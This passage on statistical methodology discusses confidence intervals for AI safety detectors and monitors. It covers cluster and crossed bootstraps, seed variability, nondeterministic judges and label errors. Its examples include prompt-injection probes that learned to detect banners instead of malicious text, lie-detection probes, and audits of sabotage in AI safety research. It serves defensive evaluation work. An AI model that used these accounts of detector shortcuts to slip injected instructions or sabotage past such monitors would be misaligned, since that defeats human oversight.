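Each task contains the same eight successes and two failures, so resampling tasks does not change the estimate. The resulting interval is right for a claim about these ten templates on new tasks. A claim about new templates needs the template-level interval, which is very wide because there are only ten templates. Safety claims will usually need this second interval because attackers can write new templates.

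Two safety evaluations compare row-level and cluster-aware intervals. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) measures how often medical AI agents access protected health information without disclosing it. It resampled 100 patients, each of whom went through every combination of test conditions. For two of the rates, the design effect was between 0.28 and 0.88, so the patient-level intervals were 6% to 47% narrower than the row-level ones. This is likely because, as in the tasks row of the table, much of the variation in the outcome came from the conditions, and every patient had the same mix of them. The paper states that the patient-level intervals reflect only uncertainty about the sample of patients.

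In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) compared intervals for attack success on four sets of prompts from Garak, a tool for probing language models. They grouped prompts by the similarity of their text embeddings, so they didn't need template labels. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Yet the cluster-aware intervals were often narrower than the ordinary ones. For one model and one type of attack, the ordinary interval ran from 0.22 to 0.40 and the cluster-aware interval from 0.24 to 0.28.

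This does not show that the ordinary interval was too cautious. Llewellyn and colleagues used a Bayesian model that estimates a success rate for each cluster and averages over the clusters in the benchmark. The model leaves out the variation that would come from drawing different clusters, which a cluster bootstrap measures.

A claim about both new templates and new tasks requires a crossed bootstrap. The researcher resamples templates and tasks separately, then multiplies the two counts to get each row's number of copies. If a row's template is drawn twice and its task three times, the row appears six times. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) used this method for an AUROC whose rows shared both experiments and auditors, and obtained an interval from 0.37 to 0.77. The method tends to produce intervals that are too wide. The product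 of the two counts has a variance of about 3, compared with 1 for a single count, so the bootstrap counts the variance from row-specific noise about three times.

A simpler option is to repeat the cluster bootstrap with different groupings. *SameFact* resamples matched pairs for its main intervals, then checks its results by resampling 43 template families and, separately, 51 combinations of context and template family. If the intervals differ noticeably, the interval to report is the one for the broader claim.

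### When there are few clusters

A benchmark with 5,000 rows from five templates gives the cluster bootstrap only five independent units to resample, so only 126 different replicates are possible. For a mean, with equal-sized clusters and roughly normal cluster averages, the 95% interval is typically about 37% too narrow. Part of the error occurs because the variance between replicates is only four fifths of the unbiased estimate. The rest occurs because a variance estimated from five clusters is imprecise, which the t distribution accounts for by using a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96. With 20 clusters, the interval is about 9% too narrow.

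*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested several remedies on simulated texts nested within people. The population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people, so ρ was about 0.11. Anglin drew 1,000 samples at each sample size, which ranged from 5 to 50 people with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each.

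With about 30 texts per person, a standard interval for proportions that ignored the nesting covered the true value only about 65% of the time. The design effect of about 4.2 implies nearly the same coverage, 66%, because it makes the interval half as wide as it should be.

Anglin's regularised cluster bootstrap adds one artificial person to the sample, with one correct and one incorrect classification, before resampling. This pulls the interval towards 0.5 and prevents it from shrinking to a point when the classifier makes no mistakes. A hierarchical version draws people with replacement and then redraws texts within each drawn person. Anglin compared both with the Agresti–Coull interval, a formula for proportions that adds two successes and two failures to the data. For 20 people with about 30 texts each, the results were:

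| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Regularised cluster bootstrap | 91.7% |
| Regularised hierarchical bootstrap | 94.7% |
| Agresti–Coull with the effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull with the effective sample size and a t correction for the number of people | 94.7% |

With only about three texts per person, the regularised cluster bootstrap had close to 95% coverage, while the hierarchical version gave wider intervals than necessary. A regularised bootstrap that resampled single texts averaged about 92% coverage.

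These coverage figures are for a simple proportion, such as accuracy, precision or recall. Anglin tested F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, only on independent texts. In those tests, with 30 to 100 texts, a tenth of them positive, the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage, while the regularised version almost always reached 95%. The simulations did not include AUROC. The regularised bootstrap is not straightforward to extend to AUROC, because each artificial row would need a score and the interval would depend on the score the researcher chose.

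The t correction is easier to transfer. A researcher with 12 templates could compute the clustered standard error from DeLong's components and multiply it by 2.20, the t value for 11 degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. The result is still approximate, particularly if one template has far more rows than the others. With only three or four templates, reporting the AUROC for each template separately is more informative.

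Collecting more clusters is a better remedy. In Anglin's calculations for a true rate of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.1, 400 texts give a margin of ±0.043 with ten texts per person and ±0.093 with 50. A benchmark builder with a fixed labelling budget therefore gains much more from 40 attack templates with ten rows each than from eight templates with 50.

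## Variation between seeds and retrained models

If a detector's developers trained it again, its AUROC would change, and the intervals described so far cover only part of that change.

The random seed used in training sets the starting weights, the order of the training examples and any random changes to those examples. Seed variability is how much the AUROC changes when developers repeat the training on the same data with a different seed. Retraining variability also includes the effect of newly drawn training data. Shire and Kim's logistic regression has no seed variability, but training it on different prompts would still change its weights.

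Researchers disagree about which source of randomness in training matters most. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reviews the conflicting findings. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) reported that the order of the data mattered more than the starting weights, while another group found that fixing the order had no effect. A third group found that changing a single bit of the starting weights made the networks' predictions differ as much as varying every source of randomness did. A seed experiment should therefore vary everything that would vary in a real repetition of training.

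### Three parts of the variance

Suppose a developer could train many detectors with different seeds and test each one on many benchmarks drawn from the same population. The AUROC of detector d on benchmark T is then a sum:

AUROC(d, T) = μ + D + R + I.

μ is the average AUROC over all detectors and benchmarks. The detector part D is the difference between this detector's population AUROC and μ. The row part R reflects how easy this benchmark is for detectors on average. The interaction I is the difference between this detector's AUROC on these rows and μ + D + R. If the training and the test rows are independent, the variances of D, R and I add up to the total variance.

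The row bootstrap holds the detector D fixed and estimates how much its AUROC varies across benchmarks. This variance is the sum of the row and interaction components. Testing several seeds on one benchmark holds the test rows R fixed, so the variance of their AUROCs estimates the sum of the detector and interaction components. Adding the two variances therefore counts the interaction component twice.

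In an artificial example of the interaction, half of all seeds produce a detector that ranks encoded attacks below every negative, and the other half produce one that ranks attacks in rare languages below every negative. Each detector ranks all other attacks above every negative. Encoded and rare-language attacks each make up 10% of attacks, so both detectors have a population AUROC of 0.90 and the detector part is zero. On a benchmark whose 20 positives include three encoded attacks and one in a rare language, the first detector scores 0.85 and the second 0.95. This whole gap is interaction, and it would reverse on a benchmark with one encoded attack and three in rare languages.

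| What varies | Parts included | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, for one detector (row bootstrap) | Row + interaction | 0.0045 | 0.067 |
| Seed, on one benchmark | Detector + interaction | 0.0025 | 0.050 |
| Sum of the two variances above | Detector + row + 2 × interaction | 0.0070 | 0.084 |
| New detector on a new benchmark | Detector + row + interaction | 0.0045 | 0.067 |
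| Benchmark, for the average over many seeds | Row | 0.0020 | 0.045 |

The third figure should equal the fourth if adding the variances were correct. It is too large because the interaction of 0.0025 enters twice.

### Combining a seed spread with a row standard error

Most papers that report seeds give only a standard deviation across them, which is not enough to calculate the size of the interaction between seeds and test rows. The total standard error for a new detector on a new benchmark is still at least the larger of this standard deviation and the bootstrap standard error, and at most the square root of the sum of their squares.

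For an AUROC of 0.90 with 20 positives and 200 negatives, the Hanley–McNeil standard error from sampling test rows is 0.047. If the spread across seeds is 0.014, the total standard error is at most √(0.047² + 0.014²) = 0.049, so including the seeds widens the interval by about 4%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of positives.

With roughly 2,000 rows in each class, the row standard error falls to 0.005, and the total is at most √(0.005² + 0.014²) = 0.015. The row interval would run from 0.89 to 0.91, while an interval for a newly trained detector would run from about 0.87 to 0.93. Ignoring seed variation therefore understates uncertainty most on large benchmarks, where the row interval is narrowest.

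Averaging the AUROC over many seeds shrinks the detector part and the interaction, but it cannot remove the row part, because the detectors from all seeds are tested on the same rows. In the first case, the interaction cannot exceed 0.014², so even an unlimited number of seeds would leave a standard error of at least 0.045. In the second case, five seeds would lower the standard error from at most 0.015 to at most 0.008. The average also describes the training method rather than any single detector that an operator could install.

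These calculations take the spread of 0.014 as known, but papers often estimate it from three to five runs. If AUROCs are roughly normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread is a multiple of the estimate:

| Seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 × estimate | 6.3 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.6 × estimate | 2.9 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.7 × estimate | 1.8 × estimate |
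| 20 | 0.8 × estimate | 1.5 × estimate |

A spread of 0.014 from three seeds is compatible with a true spread from 0.007 to 0.088. At the upper limit, the total in the first case could reach 0.10 instead of 0.049. Three seeds are therefore too few to show that training is stable, though they can reveal that it is badly unstable.

A researcher who stores every seed's scores on the same rows can avoid counting the interaction twice. She draws the rows of each bootstrap replicate once and computes every detector's AUROC on them. The covariance between two detectors' replicates measures how much their AUROCs rise and fall together. It estimates the row part alone, because the interaction is specific to each detector. DeLong's method gives nearly the same covariance without resampling. With m seeds, a spread s between them and an average covariance c over all pairs,

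SE² for one newly trained detector = s² + c,

SE² for the average over the m seeds = s²/m + c.

Suppose the detectors have a row standard error of 0.010, a seed spread of 0.008 and an average covariance of 0.00006. The standard error for a new detector is then 0.011, whereas adding the row and seed variances gives 0.013. The interaction variance is 0.010² − 0.00006 = 0.00004, and subtracting this from the seed variance of 0.008² leaves 0.000024 for the detector part. The detectors' population AUROCs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.005, compared with 0.008 for the measured values. With just a few seeds, the subtraction is imprecise and can give a negative variance.

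### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Jordan's study is the largest experiment described here on how much of the spread between seeds reflects real differences in quality. Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, for 0, 4, 16 or 64 passes through the training data, with 60,000 runs per setting, and measured accuracy, not AUROC.

After 64 passes, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. That gap looks large enough to matter, because for most of the benchmark's history the two leading methods differed by less than a point.

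Jordan then split the test images into two halves. If some seeds gave better networks, those networks should have done well on both halves. After 64 passes, the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. After short training, results on the two halves were much more strongly correlated, so differences between those runs were real.

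The reason is that fully trained networks made nearly independent errors on different images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and the observed share was 21.83%. Each run therefore gets a different set of images wrong, and the total number of errors varies by chance even if all runs are equally good.

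This gives a way to estimate the detector part. Each image's error rate across runs determines the variance that independent errors would produce. Subtracting that from the variance of measured accuracy, with a small correction for the number of images, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. After 64 passes, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points. The corresponding variance was about a twentieth of the variance in test-set accuracy, so nearly all of the seed spread was interaction.

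For two-class problems, Jordan derives a rule of thumb: the variance of the test error across seeds is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test rows. The rule assumes that all runs are about equally good and that their votes are calibrated, meaning that when 30% of runs put an input in a class, it belongs there about 30% of the time. With 1,000 rows and a 10% error rate, the expected standard deviation across seeds is √(0.10/2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A spread of that size would not be evidence that any seed was better than another.

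One of Jordan's theorems states that test-set variance overestimates true variance on average, and the same inequality holds for AUROC. A detector's AUROC on random test rows is an unbiased estimate of its population AUROC, so the seed variance on a benchmark is again the sum of a detector part and an interaction part, and cannot be smaller than the detector part. The factor of 20 does not carry over to AUROC, because it depends on the network, the data and the size of the test set. A larger test set reduces the interaction part but not the detector part.

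The split-half test also works for AUROC. A developer with 20 seeds can randomly divide the benchmark into two halves, each with positives and negatives, and compute every detector's AUROC on both. The covariance across seeds between the two halves' AUROCs estimates the variance due to differences between the detectors. Related rows must stay in the same half, or detectors will appear consistently good only because both halves contain paraphrases of the same attacks.

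Jordan's result has two exceptions, and both could apply to guard models. The first is unstable training. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a pretrained language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger one, a variance about 100 times as large. Many guard models are also fine-tuned language models, so a developer cannot assume that all seeds are equally good.

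The second exception is distribution shift, where the test data differ in kind from the training data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Detectors often face attacks unlike those in their training data, and models that differ only in seed and score alike on familiar attacks may score differently on new ones.

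### Measured spreads for probes

Two studies from 2026 report how much AUROC itself varies between seeds. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small probes to detect lies by four open language models. They tested 1,120 combinations of how much of the model a probe could read, the number of training transcripts and the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times, with eight draws of the data and eight probe seeds per draw. A probe seed changed only the starting weights and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

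The median standard deviation was 0.0081 across probe seeds and 0.0071 across data draws, with each draw's result averaged over its eight probe seeds. The second figure reflects both changes in training data and sampling of test rows, because each draw also assigned different statements to the test set. It may understate the variation that entirely fresh data would produce, since every draw split the same 482 statements into training and test sets.

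Some combinations were far less stable than the median. The least stable, a probe for the language model Qwen2.5-72B with hidden layers only three units wide, trained on 100 transcripts, had a standard deviation of 0.131 across seeds. This spread must mostly reflect real differences between probes, because the interaction cannot exceed the row variance. With about 1,500 test transcripts, the row standard error could hardly exceed 0.07, even if all transcripts about the same statement were redundant. In general, a seed spread far above the row standard error is evidence of real differences in quality, while a smaller spread could be entirely interaction.

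Goyal and colleagues compute their confidence intervals from the eight data draws rather than all 64 runs. Probe seeds within one draw share the same training and test transcripts, so they form a cluster. Treating all 64 runs as independent would have made the typical interval 2.1 times narrower without adding information about other data.

The paper's contour plots, however, show whichever of the 64 runs scored best on the test set. For probes that read only the reply text, with 3,000 transcripts and about 2,000 parameters, the best run on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.806, compared with an average of 0.777. Some of that gain comes from an easy test split or a lucky seed and would disappear on new statements. The averages, which the paper also reports, are a better guide to what an auditor could expect.

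The second study, *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), reports the two kinds of variation separately. Three open language models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own answers. For each model, the study compares the judge's probability of "YES" with a probe on the model's internal activations. The intervals come from 2,000 stratified replicates of the test answers, with the generated answers and the fitted probe held fixed. Across the probe's random starts, AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.014.

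That range is for individual networks, but the published probe averages the outputs of five. If averaging outputs reduced the variation as much as averaging five independent AUROCs would, the published probe's spread would be about 0.001 to 0.006. This is only a rough estimate, because averaging outputs is not the same as averaging AUROCs.

Even a small spread can change the conclusion of a close comparison. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe beat the judge built on Gemma 3 by 0.030 AUROC, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.063. A probe spread of 0.006 would widen the interval enough to include zero. The published interval supports the claim that this fitted probe ranks such answers better than the judge, but it is weaker support for the claim that another probe trained the same way would also do so.

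### One combined figure or two

Gulati and Wunder argue against merging row and fitting variation because a combined margin "would answer neither question". They are right about their two questions. Someone using their fitted probe has no reason to widen its interval to cover random starts that weren't used, and row sampling is irrelevant to how stable the fitting is on a fixed test set.

However, a researcher can use a combined figure to answer a third question, which is what AUROC to expect from a new probe trained by the same method and tested on new rows. That AUROC would vary with both the training and the rows, so an interval that omits either would be too narrow. Most claims that one training method beats another are also about new training runs and new rows.

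Medical imaging has a standard design for such claims, the multi-reader study, in which several radiologists rate the same scans and the analysis separates variation between readers from variation between scans. Hospitals want to know whether a new type of scan will help other radiologists with other patients, so the final interval includes both kinds of variation. Yousef, Wagner and Loew (2006) developed a related analysis for classifiers, in which the training set and the test set are both random samples. Seeds take the place of readers in the formula above, SE² = s²/m + c.

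The objection to a combined margin is therefore fair when the margin comes from simply adding the two published variances, but it does not apply to every combined margin. That sum counts the interaction between seeds and rows twice, and readers cannot recover the parts from it. It is better to report the row interval for the fitted detector, the spread across seeds, and, if the paper makes a claim about the method, the combined interval. Computing the combined interval requires every seed's scores on the same rows. The interval covers only the sources of randomness that the experiment varied, so varying only the probe seed does not show what new training data would do.

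Gulati and Wunder acknowledge this limit, stating that an unconditional interval would require generating the answers again and repeating the whole procedure. They refitted on resampled training data only for a secondary version of the probe. Even otherwise identical fits differed by about 0.002 AUROC because parallel threads did the arithmetic in different orders.

Compute often limits how many times a detector can be retrained. Goyal and colleagues fitted 71,680 lie-detection probes in about 458 GPU-hours, less than half a minute each, so a probe paper can rarely justify using a single seed. Fine-tuning a large guard model 20 times takes far more compute, and new training data may be even harder to obtain. Resampling the existing training rows is easier, but each resample leaves out many of the distinct rows, so the retrained detectors will usually be somewhat worse than the original.

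### When one released checkpoint is the subject

Whether a benchmark paper should report variation between seeds depends on what it evaluates. Many papers evaluate a released checkpoint, the file of trained weights that developers publish. Liu's comparison included fifteen detectors released this way.

One argument for leaving seed variation out of the interval is that everyone who installs a released detector such as PIGuard gets the same weights, because its developers made the random choices once, before release. Including seed variation would widen the interval to cover detectors that operators cannot download. Outsiders often couldn't measure that variation anyway, because they lack the training data or the money to repeat the training.

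A bootstrap interval over test rows describes only the checkpoint tested, but when one detector beats another in a table, readers usually take the result as evidence for the winner's architecture or training data. One checkpoint per method cannot support that conclusion, however many test rows there are, because a different seed might have reversed the order. Vendors also retrain detectors for new versions, and a narrow interval around the old version's score is little evidence of how the new one will perform.

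Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark result also biases the published AUROC upward. Suppose developers train ten equally good detectors whose measured AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.014, all of it from the interaction between model and test rows, and release the highest scorer. The best of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published AUROC is on average about 0.022 too high. The row bootstrap cannot correct this bias, and on a large benchmark its interval may exclude the true AUROC. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation rows avoids the bias.

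A paper that introduces a training method and claims it is better should report variation between seeds. This isn't necessary if the paper only evaluates a fixed model file and limits its conclusions to that file, provided nobody chose the file using the test rows. A paper introducing a detector often does both, so it needs to report both the variation between seeds and the uncertainty from sampling test rows. PIDS-Bench comes close to doing this for its better fine-tuned detector. The seed spread is 0.0004 and the Hanley–McNeil standard error is about 0.0006, so the combined uncertainty is at most about 0.0007. Five seeds leave the spread uncertain by a factor of almost three, but even a spread three times as large would not change the conclusion that this detector ranks the benchmark's rows almost perfectly.

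### Judges whose scores change between runs

A language model used as a judge may need no training for the task, and so have no training seed, but it can still give different scores to the same input. If it samples its answers, the wording can vary between runs. Even without sampling, the output can vary because hardware and the grouping of requests on a server can affect the arithmetic. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, language models that always chose the most likely next token produced exactly the same text on a second run only about 47% of the time.

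Each run of the judge is in effect a new detector, so the variance splits the same way. If the noise is independent from row to row, every run has the same population AUROC, so the detector part of the variance is zero and all of the variation between runs is interaction. A row bootstrap of a single run already includes this variation, because each stored score contains its own noise.

A simulation on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed supports this for accuracy. The simulated model classified inputs into four categories with a true accuracy of 70%. With 200 inputs and one run per input, intervals from the ordinary row bootstrap covered the true accuracy 96% of the time.

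Pramod and colleagues claim that a rerun of their two commercial monitors would stay within the reported intervals, which depends on the noise being independent. If it is, and the metric behaves like an average over rows, a rerun on the same transcripts falls within the 95% interval at least 83% of the time, and at least 95% of the time if noise makes up no more than half of the row-level variance. A single run cannot test whether the noise is independent. If a provider updates the model behind its service, many scores may shift together, and the stored scores would not show the change.

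Running the judge several times on each input gives a more precise estimate, but it also allows several ways to go wrong. Indeed compared four ways to use repeated runs. The results for 200 inputs with five runs each were:

| Method | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Resample inputs and keep all five runs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Resample inputs, then resample the runs of each | 98.9% | 0.078 |
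| Resample inputs and pick one run for each | 100% | 0.127 |
| Take the most common answer for each input, then resample inputs | 0% | 0.089 |

The first method is the cluster bootstrap, with each input's runs as a cluster. It is the right choice for estimating the expected accuracy of a single run. Resampling the runs within each input as well counts the noise left after averaging five runs nearly twice, because the differences between the inputs' averages already include it. Picking one run per input gives an interval that reflects the noise of a single run, even though the estimate averages five.

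The last method fails because it measures the accuracy of a majority vote instead of a single run. A majority vote is more accurate than a single answer if each answer is usually right. With two categories and an accuracy of 70% on every input, the majority of three independent runs is right 78% of the time, so an interval around 0.78 cannot be expected to contain the single-run accuracy of 0.70.

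The AUROC should likewise be computed from the kind of score the operator will use, whether that is a single score per input or an average of five. Averaging usually raises the AUROC. If the scores are normal and noise makes up half of a single run's variance within each class, averaging five runs raises an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.91. A paper that averages five scores in its benchmark but recommends calling the judge once therefore overstates how well the judge will perform. In either case, the bootstrap should resample inputs with all their runs and apply the same averaging rule in every replicate.

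Extra runs, like extra paraphrases, have limited value. If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same input, the design effect implies that using k runs multiplies the width of a mean's interval by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k). With ρ at 0.5, five runs narrow the interval by 23%, and no number of runs can narrow it by more than 29%. Five times as many inputs would narrow it by 55%.

The simulation used a ρ of only about 0.025, which made repeated runs look unusually valuable. Indeed estimated values of ρ from about 0 to 0.9 in a test on real exam questions. The post suggests three or five runs per input, or a small pilot to check whether extra runs help. The money is better spent on new rows if the judge nearly always gives the same score to the same input.

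## Errors that neither resampling nor retraining reveals

Neither resampling nor retraining changes the benchmark's labels or the way its builders made the positives differ from the negatives. If the labels or the construction method is faulty, the fault affects every replicate and every retrained detector, and readers can badly misinterpret the AUROC even when its interval is narrow.

### A probe that responded to banners

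Li, Fan and Zhuang asked in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* whether the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, reveal that an agent is looking at an injected instruction. They replayed 80 recorded tasks from Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, and gave the model the correct screenshot and action history at every step. In each task, they added an attacker's instruction to one step. They tried three places for it: a visible banner on the screenshot, the page's underlying text, and the output of a tool.

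The probe was a logistic regression on 107,520 activation values per step. It was trained on 48 tasks, validated on 12, and tested on the remaining 20, which gave 20 injected rows and about 200 clean ones. The intervals come from a cluster bootstrap over the test tasks. AUROC was 0.998 for the visible banners, with an interval from 0.991 to 1.000, 0.705 for page text, and 0.771 for tool output.

The probe might have detected malicious instructions or just the presence of a banner. To test this, Li, Fan and Zhuang drew three other kinds of banner on the same screenshots, in the same position, font and colour, and scored them with the same probe.

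| Banner | AUROC against clean screens | AUROC of malicious banners against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 (0.991 to 1.000) | |
| Same characters, scrambled | 0.998 (0.992 to 1.000) | 0.489 (0.327 to 0.647) |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 (0.982 to 1.000) | 0.718 (0.585 to 0.867) |
| No text | 0.691 (0.598 to 0.784) | 0.990 (0.970 to 1.000) |

The probe separated gibberish from clean screens as well as it separated attacks from clean screens. It had learned a shortcut, a cue that distinguishes the two classes only because of how the researchers built them.

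The cue itself is less clear. Banners without text scored much lower, so the probe was not simply detecting coloured rectangles. Meaning may have played some part, because the malicious banner outscored the harmless instruction in 18 of the 20 tasks, but that comparison used only five harmless instructions. The scrambled banners kept the attacks' letters, punctuation and capitals, so the probe could have been responding to dense text in general or to the look of these particular attacks.

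The researchers had planned an earlier control before seeing any results, using harmless banners that differed from the attacks in colour, length and style. The probe barely separated these banners from clean screens (AUROC 0.537), which wrongly suggested that it ignored harmless banners. When harmless banners matched the attacks in colour, font and approximate length, the AUROC was 0.993.

For the two text-based injections, the shortcut was even simpler. A logistic regression on four numbers reached an AUROC of 1.000 on both, with an interval from 1.000 to 1.000. One of the numbers was the difference in prompt length between a row and the clean version of the same step, which is zero for every clean row and positive for every injected one. The zero-width interval is correct because any benchmark built this way would give the same result. An operator has no clean copy to compare against,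 so this regression can't be used for detection, but it shows that a classifier can separate these rows perfectly without reading the injected text. When the researchers compared attacks with harmless insertions of similar length, the activation probe tended to score the harmless text higher, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362.

### Why the interval stayed narrow

In the test set, every positive had a banner and no negative did. Resampling can repeat or omit tasks but cannot create a negative with a banner, so detecting banners is enough to score well in every replicate. More tasks of the same kind would only have narrowed the interval.

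Refitting the probe did not expose the problem either. AUROC stayed between 0.994 and 0.998 at six strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because every fit learned from training rows with the same difference between the classes. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.492 on the correctly labelled test rows. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but a probe that relies on a shortcut would also pass this check.

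The table shows how fragile the headline figure is. AUROC is an average over negatives, so if a share w of benign screens carried harmless instructions like these, it would be

(1 − w) × 0.998 + w × 0.718.

When w is 3%, AUROC is 0.990, already below the lower end of the published interval. AUROC falls to 0.970 at 10% and 0.858 at 50%. The published interval is a reasonable estimate for screens without such banners, but many real web pages have cookie notices and tips.

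Li, Fan and Zhuang state that their intervals cover only variation between test tasks. The intervals therefore exclude variation from the choice of attack texts, among other things. All the malicious banners used one of five texts in one of three positions, and the same texts appeared in training and testing. The researchers also held out one combination of text and position at a time, which gave an average AUROC of 0.992 and a minimum of 0.879. However, the training data still contained the same text at the other two positions, so this did not test the probe on new wording.

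### An interval that contains 0.5

The AUROC of malicious against scrambled banners was 0.489, with an interval that contains 0.5 and extends up to 0.647. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.647 would mean that malicious banners score about half a standard deviation higher than scrambled ones. There is too little data to rule out a difference of that size in either direction, so the result does not prove that the probe scores the two kinds equally.

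To support a claim of equality, a researcher would choose a margin in advance, such as 0.45 to 0.55, and require the whole interval to lie inside it. Near 0.5, with n independent rows in each class, the standard error of AUROC is about 1/√(6n). Even if the estimate were exactly 0.500, the interval would fit inside that margin only with about 260 or more rows per class, and this comparison had 20.

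Scrambled banners scored 0.998 against clean screens, so a high score does not require readable instructions. This weakens the headline result even if scrambled and readable banners do not score equally. The researchers call the controls exploratory because they added them after seeing the headline 0.998 and used the same 20 test tasks. They also studied only one model in detail, on one benchmark.

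### Wrong labels

The bootstrap copies each row together with its label, so a wrong label stays wrong in every replicate that includes the row. A single error can matter on a small benchmark. With 20 positives, each contributes up to 0.05 to AUROC. Suppose one of the 20 is a harmless row mislabeled as an attack. A detector that ranks every real attack above every harmless row, and gives the mislabeled row the lowest score of all, has a measured AUROC of 0.95 instead of 1.

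An attack mislabelled as benign among 200 negatives can change AUROC by only about 0.005, but it can lower average precision much more. In the earlier example with a single negative at the top of an otherwise perfect ranking, AP was 0.868. If that negative is really an attack, the detector made no mistakes and its AP should be 1.

Systematic errors are worse because collecting more rows doesn't reduce their effect. Liu first labelled an AgentDojo output as injected if it contained the attack text word for word. Each of the three attack templates produced 144 outputs, and this search missed every output from one template because AgentDojo reformats text that runs over several lines. Those 144 attacks would have been among the 729 outputs labelled benign, so a perfect detector would have appeared to raise false alarms on 20% of the outputs labelled benign. If it scored the three templates alike,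 its AUROC would have been about 0.90, with a row-level interval of roughly 0.88 to 0.92. Resampling the original table would not have revealed the problem, but Liu noticed it and changed the labelling method.

Label errors that have nothing to do with the scores pull AUROC towards 0.5. If a is the share of recorded positives that are really negative, and b is the share of recorded negatives that are really positive, then

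measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With 5% label errors in each class, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.905. The formula assumes that, within each true class, the mislabelled rows have the same score distribution as the correctly labelled ones. That assumption may fail when a language model supplies the labels. If the labelling model and the detector misclassify the same rows, the wrong labels agree with the detector's scores, and the measured AUROC can be too high.

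Rechecking a random sample of rows gives an unbiased estimate of the label error rate. The lowest-scoring positives and highest-scoring negatives affect the result most, but correcting only those rows biases the AUROC upwards, because it removes the errors that lower the AUROC and keeps the ones that raise it.

### What hand-written rows are a sample of

People invent hand-written attacks or collect the ones that are easy to find. There is no list of all possible attacks to draw from, so hand-written attacks do not come from an obvious population.

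Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020) argue in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?* that standard errors, p-values and confidence intervals lose their meaning when nobody drew a random sample, because there is then no variation between random samples to describe. Assuming that the data are a random sample does not solve this problem. They write about the social sciences, where researchers often survey whoever is available. In their view, researchers who cannot correct for how their data were selected should describe those data and leave the intervals out.

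Hirschauer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data that cover an entire population. For a random sample of n items from a population of N, the standard error includes the factor √(1 − n/N), which is zero when n equals N. If the benchmark is the population of interest, the AUROC of a detector with fixed scores is known exactly and needs no interval.

The usual reply is to treat the questions in an evaluation as only a sample from a larger population. Miller supposes that they were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". The estimate then concerns the underlying skill that the evaluation is supposed to measure.

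The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepts both views as answers to different questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises its publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy across a wider universe of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions. The ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in the wider universe. NIST leaves the choice between them to the evaluator, who should state it and any assumptions.

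NIST's summary concerns accuracy, but the distinction applies equally to AUROC, and the row bootstrap estimates uncertainty about the wider universe, or super-population. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) suggests targeting the fixed benchmark when comparing two models on the same problems or auditing a fixed collection, and the super-population when the problems stand in for a larger class of tasks. Safety claims are usually about the larger class, since few people care about a guard model's performance on 200 particular prompts.

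These replies make the target population explicit, but they do not show that a benchmark is a random sample of it. Defining the population as "similar questions" leaves open what counts as similar. A more modest reading is that if the same people wrote another benchmark in the same way, the AUROC would typically differ by about this much. A smaller difference between two benchmark results therefore needs no special explanation. Hirschauer and colleagues are still right about the more ambitious reading, because the calculation does not connect the written attacks to those that real attackers will use.

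Some benchmarks sample part of their material at random. Li, Fan and Zhuang drew their 80 tasks at random from Mind2Web's test tasks, within length groups, so the interval refers to a definite population of tasks. The five attack texts were not drawn from any such population.

A known selection bias can sometimes be corrected. In an example from Hirschauer and colleagues, 20% of men and 10% of women answer a survey, so each woman's answer receives twice the weight of a man's. This lowers the estimated average from 6 to 5.5. Benchmark builders could weight each type of attack by its frequency in real traffic, if they knew that frequency. But weighting cannot correct for a type of attack that is missing from the benchmark.

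### Overlap between training and test material

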